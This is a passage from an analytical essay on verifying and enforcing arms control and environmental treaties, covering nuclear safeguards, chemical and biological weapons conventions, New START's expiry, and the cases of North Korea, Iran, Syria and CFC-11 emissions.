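The timing of Biopreparat supports the view that the treaty gave the Soviet Union cover, because Moscow expanded its programme just after the United States had destroyed its own weapons and agreed not to inspect. But Nixon had decided to give up the American weapons before the treaty existed, and the Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons for decades. It would probably have continued without any treaty. The ban gave Moscow a reason to disguise the programme as civilian research, and little in the record suggests that the ban made the programme smaller.

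Others argue that the convention ended programmes elsewhere and kept the weapon illegitimate. CBW Events credits it with a major part in preventing the wide spread of germ weapons that many had feared. The evidence that it ended programmes is thin. Britain had already stopped making such weapons in the 1950s, and most other parties never had any. South Africa ran a secret programme in the 1980s while it was a party, and Iraq, which had signed but not ratified, filled bombs and missiles with anthrax and toxins before the 1991 Gulf War.

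There is better evidence that the ban discouraged new programmes. Pasechnik and Alibek's revelations that the Soviet Union had cheated for nearly two decades gave the United States a strong excuse to resume its own programme, and it could have withdrawn from the convention on three months' notice. It neither resumed the programme nor withdrew. The military doubts that had persuaded Nixon still applied, so the treaty was not the only reason, but reviving the programme would have meant openly leaving a ban that almost every ally had joined.

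The stigma against germ weapons did less to restrain governments that were willing to lie. No government today openly claims to have germ weapons, and the Soviet Union denied having them for as long as it could. Its denials protected its reputation until Pasechnik defected, about sixteen years after Biopreparat was founded. Even then, Britain and the United States limited their pressure on Moscow because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev and, later, Yeltsin.

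## Inspection between states that do not trust each other

Where a treaty provides for inspectors, they have two tasks. They check what a state has declared, for example whether a depot holds the 400 missiles on the state's list. They also look for anything the state left off the list, which is much harder because it may mean searching a whole country. For this search, governments rely heavily on national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the verification of a future AI agreement into checking declared uses of AI chips and detecting undeclared ones.

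### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, appeared that March. All five consultants agreed that a ban on atomic weapons would give no security if it relied on inspection alone.

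Their main reason was that making nuclear power and making a bomb require most of the same steps. A country could lawfully mine uranium, enrich it and build up stocks, and only its promise would keep it from taking the last step to a bomb. Its rivals would suspect it of planning to break that promise, which would give them a motive to start secret work of their own.

The consultants also doubted that anyone could staff such a system. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students. They would need to know as much as the plant's operators, because nobody can search for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. Few able scientists would want to spend their careers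 looking for bad faith in others.

The consultants proposed that an international authority carry out the dangerous activities itself and leave the safe ones to nations and companies. This division seemed possible because every route to a bomb began with uranium. It would also make inspection much simpler. A national enrichment plant would itself be a violation, so an inspector who found one would not have to prove what it was for. The biological convention has no such clear signal because it judges activities by their purpose. The consultants wanted the signal to come early enough for other countries to act. Analysts now discuss this in terms of breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to get from the start of cheating, open or hidden, to the forbidden result.

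### The Baruch Plan

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations, and Baruch added penalties to it. On 14 June 1946 he called for swift and certain punishment of violators and said that no state should be able to protect itself with a veto. Acheson and Lilienthal thought this was a mistake, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were.

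Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of them American, and would work out controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. Under the American plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union would meanwhile have to open its territory and hand its uranium to an authority in which Western governments and their friends would probably have a majority.

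The UN commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect without Soviet consent, and the talks lapsed in 1948. Dropping the demand about the veto would probably not have saved the plan, because Stalin already had a bomb project under way and neither government would disarm or open itself to inspection first. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

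### How nuclear safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted much of the arrangement that the consultants had rejected. Countries run their own reactors and enrichment plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects them. Its inspectors try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a bomb. They aim to detect the loss sooner if the material could be turned into a weapon quickly.

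| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Within one month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Within one month |
| Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Within three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Within one year |

Inspection begins with accounts of material. A plant that starts the year with 500 kg, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg should end it with 520 kg. If the operator measures 517 kg, the 3 kg unaccounted for may be due to measurement error, material stuck in the pipes, or theft. Inspectors compare the plant's books with the reports the state has sent to the agency, and measure some of the material themselves.

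Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and if it is intact, inspectors need not measure the contents again. Cameras record movements in places such as the ponds where used fuel cools. If a seal is broken or a recording has a gap, the operator must explain it and the inspectors must recount, although neither is proof of theft.

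Material accounts become less useful as plants grow. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement uncertainty amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. At such plants the agency depends more on cameras, instruments built into the process and frequent checks.

### Checking a sample

Inspectors rarely have time to examine everything, so they pick items at random. If a share *f* of the items is falsified and inspectors check *n* of them from a large stock, the chance of finding at least one false item is

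1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 5% of the items are falsified, inspectors who check 45 items have about a 90% chance of finding at least one falsified item. The size of a large stock hardly matters, so 45 checks work about as well for 100,000 items as for 10,000. The chance falls sharply if the cheater falsifies a smaller share. If only 1% of the items are false, 45 checks give a 36% chance, and inspectors need about 230 checks to reach 90%.

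The formula assumes that checking a false item always exposes it. If each check has only an even chance of doing so, 45 checks when 5% of items are false have a 68% chance of finding at least one, instead of 90%. A cheater can exploit this by spreading a theft over many containers. To steal 8 kg from one-kilogram containers, it can empty eight or take ten grams from each of 800. Inspectors therefore test many containers with a quick instrument that can detect an empty one, and a few with a precise instrument that can detect a missing 1%.

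### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place each time. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings on the same site and at secret sites elsewhere. One of its methods used giant magnets to separate the isotopes. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, and few people expected anyone to revive it. Iraq escaped notice with a design that American scientists had published, rather than the kind of unknown design that had worried the consultants of 1946.

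The inspectors had kept their accounts with reasonable care, but the usual agreement took them only to agreed points at declared sites. The agency could demand a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to enter an undeclared site. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to divert its declared reactor fuel to make one bomb before inspectors noticed, but the war ended that attempt.

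After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council required it to admit inspectors anywhere. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Despite the inspectors' powers, Iraq kept hiding parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel, as Coe and Vaynman recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019).

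The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement its board approved in 1997. States that accept it report on much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories can tell from microscopic particles whether someone has enriched uranium there.

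These powers would have made the hidden work at Tuwaitha much riskier for Iraq. They would have helped less with the secret sites elsewhere, because inspectors must know which sites to ask to visit. The protocol is also voluntary, and although more than 140 states have brought it into force, a government planning a secret programme has good reason not to.

### Missiles and chemical stocks

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but the banned missiles travelled on vehicles that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials later decided they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors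 would see stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

In the second round the two governments settled for less access. Each side kept inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a legal long-range missile with a stage that looked much like part of a banned missile. American inspectors used a sensor that could tell the two types apart without revealing the legal missile's design. Other teams watched the banned missiles being destroyed and made short-notice visits to declared bases.

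The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991. Of these, 1,846 were Soviet and 846 were American, according to the breakdown in Nanias's *40 ročný odkaz z minulosti* (2026). The right to inspect ended in 2001, but the ban continued. The United States later used its own intelligence to accuse Russia of building a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

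Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have inspected far more countries. They stayed at destruction plants while the plants were operating and confirmed the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, the entire stock declared by the convention's parties. Russia held nearly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon in July 2023, more than a decade after the final deadline.

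Inspectors also make routine visits to the chemical industry, up to 241 a year among roughly 5,000 eligible sites. They visit plants more often if the chemicals handled there are closely related to weapons. Governments therefore know in advance that even a declared factory that looks honest may be inspected, but these visits do not cover undeclared factories.

Challenge inspections were meant to fill that gap, but no party requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The inspected state may protect its secrets through "managed access", which lets it cover equipment, switch off computers and negotiate which rooms the team enters. It also has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let the inspectors inside the site's boundary, and could get rid of a few kilograms of chemicals in that time. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and may face a challenge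 in return.

Destruction totals are therefore poor evidence of whether a state has hidden stocks. In 2018, less than six months after inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. In a separate case, Syria left chemicals out of its declaration.

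### Why states refuse inspectors

Inspection costs very little compared with an arms race, yet states seldom agree to it. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because an inspector who can see enough to rule out cheating can often see enough to help an attack. A workable agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating without giving the inspecting state so much useful information that it would rather attack, or build weapons of its own, than keep the deal.

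Their model has two states. One may try to arm in secret, and the other watches and can respond with war, sanctions or an arms race. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

On the right, λ is the chance that one attempt to arm succeeds, *G* is the gain from success compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. On the left, τ is the chance that the watching state detects a failed or unfinished attempt, and *S* is what the two states save by having a deal. The watching state could offer all of that saving as a reward for keeping the deal. The cheater loses the reward if it is caught, or if it succeeds and its new weapons become known.

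Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attempt costs 1, has a 10% chance of success and gains 40 if it succeeds, and that the deal saves 10. The right side is then 3, and a 22% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the chance of success doubles, the right side rises to 7 and deterrence requires a 62.5% chance of detection. If the state can safely allow only enough inspection for a 50% chance of detection, no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

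Arms control between the world wars fits this reasoning. Britain, the United States, Japan and others limited their battleships in the 1920s without inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies and journalists could see the work. Land and air forces were harder to count, since an aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Britain refused inspections of these forces, partly because they would have exposed its low stocks of war material, which one minister described as the "bareness of the cupboard".

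Iraq after 1991 is a striking case of inspections threatening a ruler's safety. The security office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him from assassins, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspecting either would have shown the United States, which was encouraging his overthrow, how to reach him. The CIA did place agents in the inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. The United States invaded in 2003 and found none.

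Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it does not show that the same trade-off caused every failure among them. They judge how severe the trade-off was mainly from what officials said, and an official who dislikes an agreement for other reasons can still give the risk of spying as the reason. They also cite British and French confidence in the inspection of Germany after 1919, yet in the 1920s the German army was secretly training with aircraft and tanks in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not go.

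Some of the model's assumptions favor inspection. It assumes there are no false alarms, although Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of them would not change the result much. Iraq in 2003 was a disastrous false alarm, though better access might have prevented it. Their article models only one state arming, but an appendix extends the result to two.

The model also assumes that a state acts on the cheating it finds. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American policy institute sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States often avoids confronting violators to protect the negotiations. If so, better inspection would deter much less cheating than the formula implies.

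Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that the trade-off in inspection terms matters only once two governments are willing to strike a deal. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), finds that governments negotiate for advantage as well as for stability and disarmament. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should prefer to get it cheaply. That is true in their model, but a government that expects to win an arms race may find no terms its rival would accept.

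Vaynman has since given politics a larger role. Her book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. The INF Treaty fits both accounts. Soviet leaders dropped their objections to inspection after deciding that their generals had exaggerated the danger, but only after Gorbachev came to power in 1985.

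### The end of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. In some of these, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered so that inspectors could check the number without learning how the weapons were built.

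New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. It complained that the United States had wrongly removed weapons from the count by calling them "converted". Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), from Russian state media, lists 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers among the weapons removed.

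Vladimir Putin also objected to admitting American inspectors to nuclear bases while Ukraine, with Western help, was attacking some of them. This is close to Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, since what the inspectors learned might have helped an enemy choose targets. But the inspections had run for nine years without either country treating them as an unacceptable risk. The difference now was the war, and Russia could also use the suspension to put pressure on Washington.

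In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended. President Donald Trump did not take up the offer. He wanted an agreement that included China. He called New START "a badly negotiated deal" that was "being grossly violated", according to Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

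Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months. But according to *Садитесь, тройка!*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the two countries were left with no formal limits, no tacit understanding and no talks on new limits. If there was such a deal, neither government has treated it as a lasting commitment.

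It is too early to measure how the treaty's end has affected the arsenals. Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch* reports estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that Russia's deployed warheads rose from 1,588 in 2022 to 1,796 in January 2026, while the American number stayed at about 1,770. Both figures date from before the treaty expired. They do not prove that either country exceeded the treaty's limit of 1,550, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

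Later changes will be harder to see. Each country can still use satellites to count the other's silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Both have missiles that can carry more warheads than they did under the treaty, so either could deploy more warheads without building new missiles.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits. Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives estimates of just over 600 warheads for China and more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. China therefore has little reason to accept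 equal limits. Trump said that when he asked China to stop building weapons, it asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his own.

Trump, Xi and Putin set no timetable for the dialogue. Putin said their declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

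## What states do once a violation is found

Inspectors and satellites can show that a state has broken an agreement, but they cannot make it stop. Other governments have to decide whether they believe the evidence and what they will give up or risk to act on it. The American strategist Fred Iklé described this problem in a 1961 article, *After Detection—What?* He argued that detection deters a government from cheating only if it fears how other states will respond.

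The mildest response is technical help, which suits a government that wants to comply but lacks money or trained staff. Governments can also take away a violator's vote in the treaty organisation, stop trading with it in the goods the treaty covers, or impose sanctions on its whole economy. Some have sabotaged or bombed a forbidden programme.

### Outcasting

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, call enforcement by exclusion "outcasting". Loss of rights, trade limits and sanctions are all forms of it. One of their examples is medieval Iceland, which had no police. When the assembly outlawed a man, ordinary people carried out the sentence, mainly by shutting him out of their society. Similarly, under the postal treaties, if a country blocks the passage of foreign mail, other members may stop exchanging mail with it. In a short summary of their argument, Opinio Juris' *Outcasting*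 (2011), they stress that outcasting is much more than shaming.

For many bans, states cannot usefully respond to a violation in kind. Answering torture with torture would only add to the harm, and the same is true of pollution or a secret weapons programme. The treaty then needs to provide some other benefit that members can withdraw from a violator. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets its parties trade those chemicals with one another but not with outsiders, and they can suspend a violator's trading rights. The IAEA can withdraw the help it offers members with peaceful nuclear technology.

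Most of the systems that Hathaway and Shapiro describe require an authoritative body to rule on the violation before other states may punish it. A vote by the members or a smaller council can take the place of a court ruling, and it makes it harder for a government to use a false accusation as an excuse for trade barriers.

Outcasting also costs the states that do it, because they lose trade with the violator. One remedy is to make participation compulsory. In 1992 the Security Council ordered every UN member to join sanctions on Libya, and Libya eventually handed over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. By contrast, the Council's arms embargo on South Africa began in 1963 but was voluntary until 1977.

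Hathaway and Shapiro admit that outcasting has limits. It has little effect on a country like military-ruled Burma, which had already cut most of its ties with the world. It also favours large economies. Antigua won a trade case against the United States over internet gambling and received permission to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but had not done so by 2011. It bought 58% of its imports from the United States, so it had far more to lose from a trade dispute than the United States did.

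Outcasting works best when the other states can withhold the benefit by themselves. They don't need a country's cooperation to stop buying its oil, but if they order a dangerous ship to stay in port, someone may have to stop it from sailing. Similarly, a country that still has to import AI chips is easier to punish than one that already has enough.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. Within months, inspectors found that their samples did not match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had separated. American satellite images also showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused the IAEA's request to inspect them, and on 12 March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

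On 1 April the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states, found North Korea in "non-compliance" and reported it to the Security Council. The Council did little in response. According to a chronology on a United Nations website, it voted on 11 May to "invite" North Korea to meet its obligations, with 13 members in favour and China and Pakistan abstaining. A month later, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

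The following spring, North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of its past plutonium production. The IAEA suspended its technical aid on 10 June 1994, and North Korea left the agency three days later. The aid was worth too little to change North Korea's policy, and suspending it did not get the inspectors in. The United States was considering air strikes when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and helped restart talks.

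In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants, let the IAEA monitor the freeze and remain in the treaty. In return, according to NTI, an international consortium would finance and build two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, totalling about 2,000 megawatts, by 2003. North Korea would also get fuel oil. The freeze lasted eight years, longer than any other limit on the programme. But the new reactors were years behind schedule, and in October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of a secret effort to enrich uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors.

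When the Security Council considered sanctions, North Korea threatened war (RFE/RL, 2003). On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It argued that it could leave almost at once because it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993. International Peace Institute (2010), a briefing for that year's treaty conference, still listed North Korea's legal status and the adequacy of the withdrawal rules among the issues for delegates.

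A state can exploit the right to withdraw by training its scientists and building its plants as a member, then leaving shortly before it makes a weapon. The Security Council declared in 2009 that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. That rule preserves a legal claim against the state, but someone still has to enforce that claim.

The Security Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon and more than thirteen years after the IAEA had reported the breach. By 2017 North Korea had carried out five more tests, and the sanctions covered most of its exports. China, its main trading partner, enforced them unevenly because it feared a collapse on its border more than the bombs. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored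 the sanctions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

### Iran

An Iranian exile group revealed in August 2002 that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors confirmed the plant's existence and found that Iran had hidden nuclear work for about eighteen years. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the Security Council the following February. The delay was partly deliberate, because Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate a halt to enrichment.

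The Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. Iran kept enriching uranium and went from a few hundred centrifuges, the machines used for enrichment, to about 19,000 by 2013. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, made roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz spin until they broke. Iran replaced them within months. American and European sanctions on its oil and banks did more damage from 2012 and roughly halved its oil exports.

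In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kg of it, and admit inspectors to its whole fuel cycle. American officials calculated that these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. In return, the other governments lifted most of the nuclear sanctions. Supporters of sanctions credit them with getting Iran to negotiate, but the United States had also dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching altogether and accepted a limited programme.

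The deal also included a way around the veto, which diplomats called "snapback". If a participant complained of a serious breach, the Security Council had 30 days to vote to keep the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore sanctions but not to prevent their return.

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the limits. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. By 2021 it was enriching to 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in non-compliance, mainly because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, in an operation it had prepared long before the vote, and the United States bombed the main enrichment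 sites on 22 June.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback that August, and the UN sanctions returned in late September. The mechanism prevented Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, from vetoing the decision, but both said it had no legal force and that they would not implement the sanctions.

No member of the IAEA's Board can veto its decisions, and the Board kept pressing Iran. In November 2025 it voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand that Iran account for the uranium "without delay", Radio Farda (2025) reported. Russia, China and Niger voted against. In February 2026 American and Israeli strikes began a second war and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

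By November 2026 inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites. According to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), their only visit since the first strikes was to the Bushehr power plant, from 12 to 15 September. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June. Israel attacked that day, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

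The IAEA also does not know what happened to Iran's most highly enriched uranium. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60% on the day of the attack. This contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. Since the IAEA counts 25 kg as potentially enough for a bomb, further enrichment could yield material for about ten bombs. As Libnanews points out, the IAEA's inability to account for the uranium is a failure of verification and does not prove that Iran has diverted it.

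The strikes destroyed machines and set back enrichment. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council on 28 October 2026 that it had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. But La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) also quotes an Iranian deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, who ruled out access until Iran's conditions are met and the war ends for good. He suspected that the request for inspections was meant to show how well American weapons had worked. Iran may be using this as an excuse, but a damage report from inspectors would help an enemy plan its next attack. Before June 2025 the world knew how much uranium Iran had and roughly where it was, but the attacks ended that knowledge.

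### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports more than 1,400 deaths, though other counts are lower. UN investigators, who were already in the city, confirmed within weeks that sarin had been used. The United States prepared air strikes against President Bashar al-Assad's forces. To avoid them, Syria accepted a plan that Russia and the United States had drawn up and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

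Before Syria, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention's inspectorate, had never had to remove an arsenal during a civil war. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014, ten months after the Ghouta attack. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea.

Syrian forces were by then dropping barrels of chlorine on rebel towns. Chlorine has many lawful industrial uses, so Syria had been allowed to keep its supplies, but using it as a weapon broke the convention. Sarin attacks also resumed, and one in April 2017 killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. When a joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government, Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. The United States struck a Syrian airbase after the Khan Shaykhun attack, and in April 2018 it struck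 several chemical sites together with Britain and France. Reports of gas attacks became much rarer after that, but Assad had also retaken most of the rebel areas around the capital and had less use for gas.

In 2018 the convention's parties got around the Russian veto by voting to let the OPCW name those responsible for attacks in Syria. Its new team blamed the Syrian air force for several of them, and in April 2021 the parties suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. The penalty came almost eight years after Ghouta and did Assad little harm.

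Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW's inspectors back. Syria had declared 26 sites in 2013, but the OPCW suspects about 100 more, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May 2026, OPCW inspectors visited some of these and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. According to Arab 48 (2026), the Syrian mission described 54 bombs like those Assad's forces used at Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used at Ghouta. It also said that police had arrested 18 suspects. The mission speaks for a government that wants to convict Assad's officials, but OPCW inspectors checked the weapons themselves.

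In August the inspectors confirmed that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such effort since 2014. Asharq Al-Awsat adds that Syria has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and that a team found more suspected weapons equipment in November. The OPCW repeatedly reported gaps in Syria's declaration after 2013, but it took a change of government to reveal some of what Syria had concealed.

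The threat of force in 2013 still achieved a good deal. It made Assad give up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that he could have used, or that the Islamic State group, which also used chemical weapons in the war, might have captured. Giving them up prevented the air strikes, but he kept enough to go on killing. JNS's *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) notes that the destruction mission was widely criticized because the attacks continued. That criticism is fair if the aim was to end gas warfare in Syria.

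### CFC-11 and the Montreal Protocol

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It rises into the upper atmosphere and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol required countries to end almost all production by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaks the gas, but the leak should shrink each year.

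Scientists can calculate how much CFC-11 the world emits without visiting a factory. They measure its concentration in remote places and know roughly how fast the atmosphere destroys it. If, hypothetically, the atmosphere destroys 100 units a year but the total falls by only 40, somebody must have released 60.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used this method on measurements by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. From 2002 to 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year. From 2015 to 2017 it fell by only 1.0 part per trillion a year. They calculated that emissions had risen from 54 to 67 gigagrams a year (one gigagram is 1,000 tonnes), an increase of 13 ± 5 gigagrams, or about 25%.

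They then tested other explanations. Changes in upper-atmosphere winds could have slowed the decline and, based on computer models, might have accounted for as much as half of the apparent increase. But winds alone did not explain why the gap in CFC-11 between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%. Old foam could have been the source only if its leakage rate had jumped by an improbable amount. In air reaching the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii from eastern Asia, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases. The most likely cause was new, unreported production.

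The paper appeared in May 2018. That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal substitutes. In 2019 a team including Matt Rigby, who had worked on the first paper, used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to locate the source more precisely. They found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7 gigagrams a year, at least 40–60% of the global increase, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nobody has fully explained the rest. Large parts of the world have no measuring station close enough to trace a source.

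China inspected foam factories, closed illegal producers and promised tighter monitoring, although its officials reported finding far less CFC-11 than the atmospheric measurements implied. Two studies in 2021 showed that global emissions dropped by 18 ± 6 gigagrams between 2018 and 2019, to about 52, and that those from eastern China fell to 5, slightly below their level before the rise. The Protocol's parties discussed the problem at their meetings and asked for more information, but never suspended China's trading rights.

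The threat of trade measures may still have mattered. China exports refrigerators, air conditioners and the chemicals that go into them. It had also received money to close its CFC plants, from a fund that richer parties to the Protocol pay into, and it cared about its reputation. Each of these gave China a reason to comply, so we cannot tell from the figures how much each one mattered.

Russia is a more direct example of the trade measures in use. In 1995 it told the other parties that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. They restricted its exports of the chemicals to a few neighbouring states, and foreign donors paid much of the cost of closing its factories. Russia protested but ended production in 2000.

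### Why some responses worked

The table compares the four main cases. Times run from the event named in each entry.

| | North Korea | Iran | Syria | CFC-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the violation | IAEA inspectors, with American satellite images | An exile group, then IAEA inspectors | UN and OPCW investigators | Atmospheric scientists |
| Who judged it | IAEA Board | IAEA Board | UN–OPCW team, then the convention's parties | No formal ruling against China |
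| Main responses | Aid for a freeze, then sanctions | Sanctions, sabotage, a deal, air strikes | Threat of force, air strikes, loss of voting rights | Publicity and Chinese policing |
| How long it took | 18 months from finding to freeze, 13 years to UN sanctions | 13 years from exposure to deal | 10 months from Ghouta to removal of declared chemicals | About 5 years to detect, 1 to 2 more for emissions to fall |
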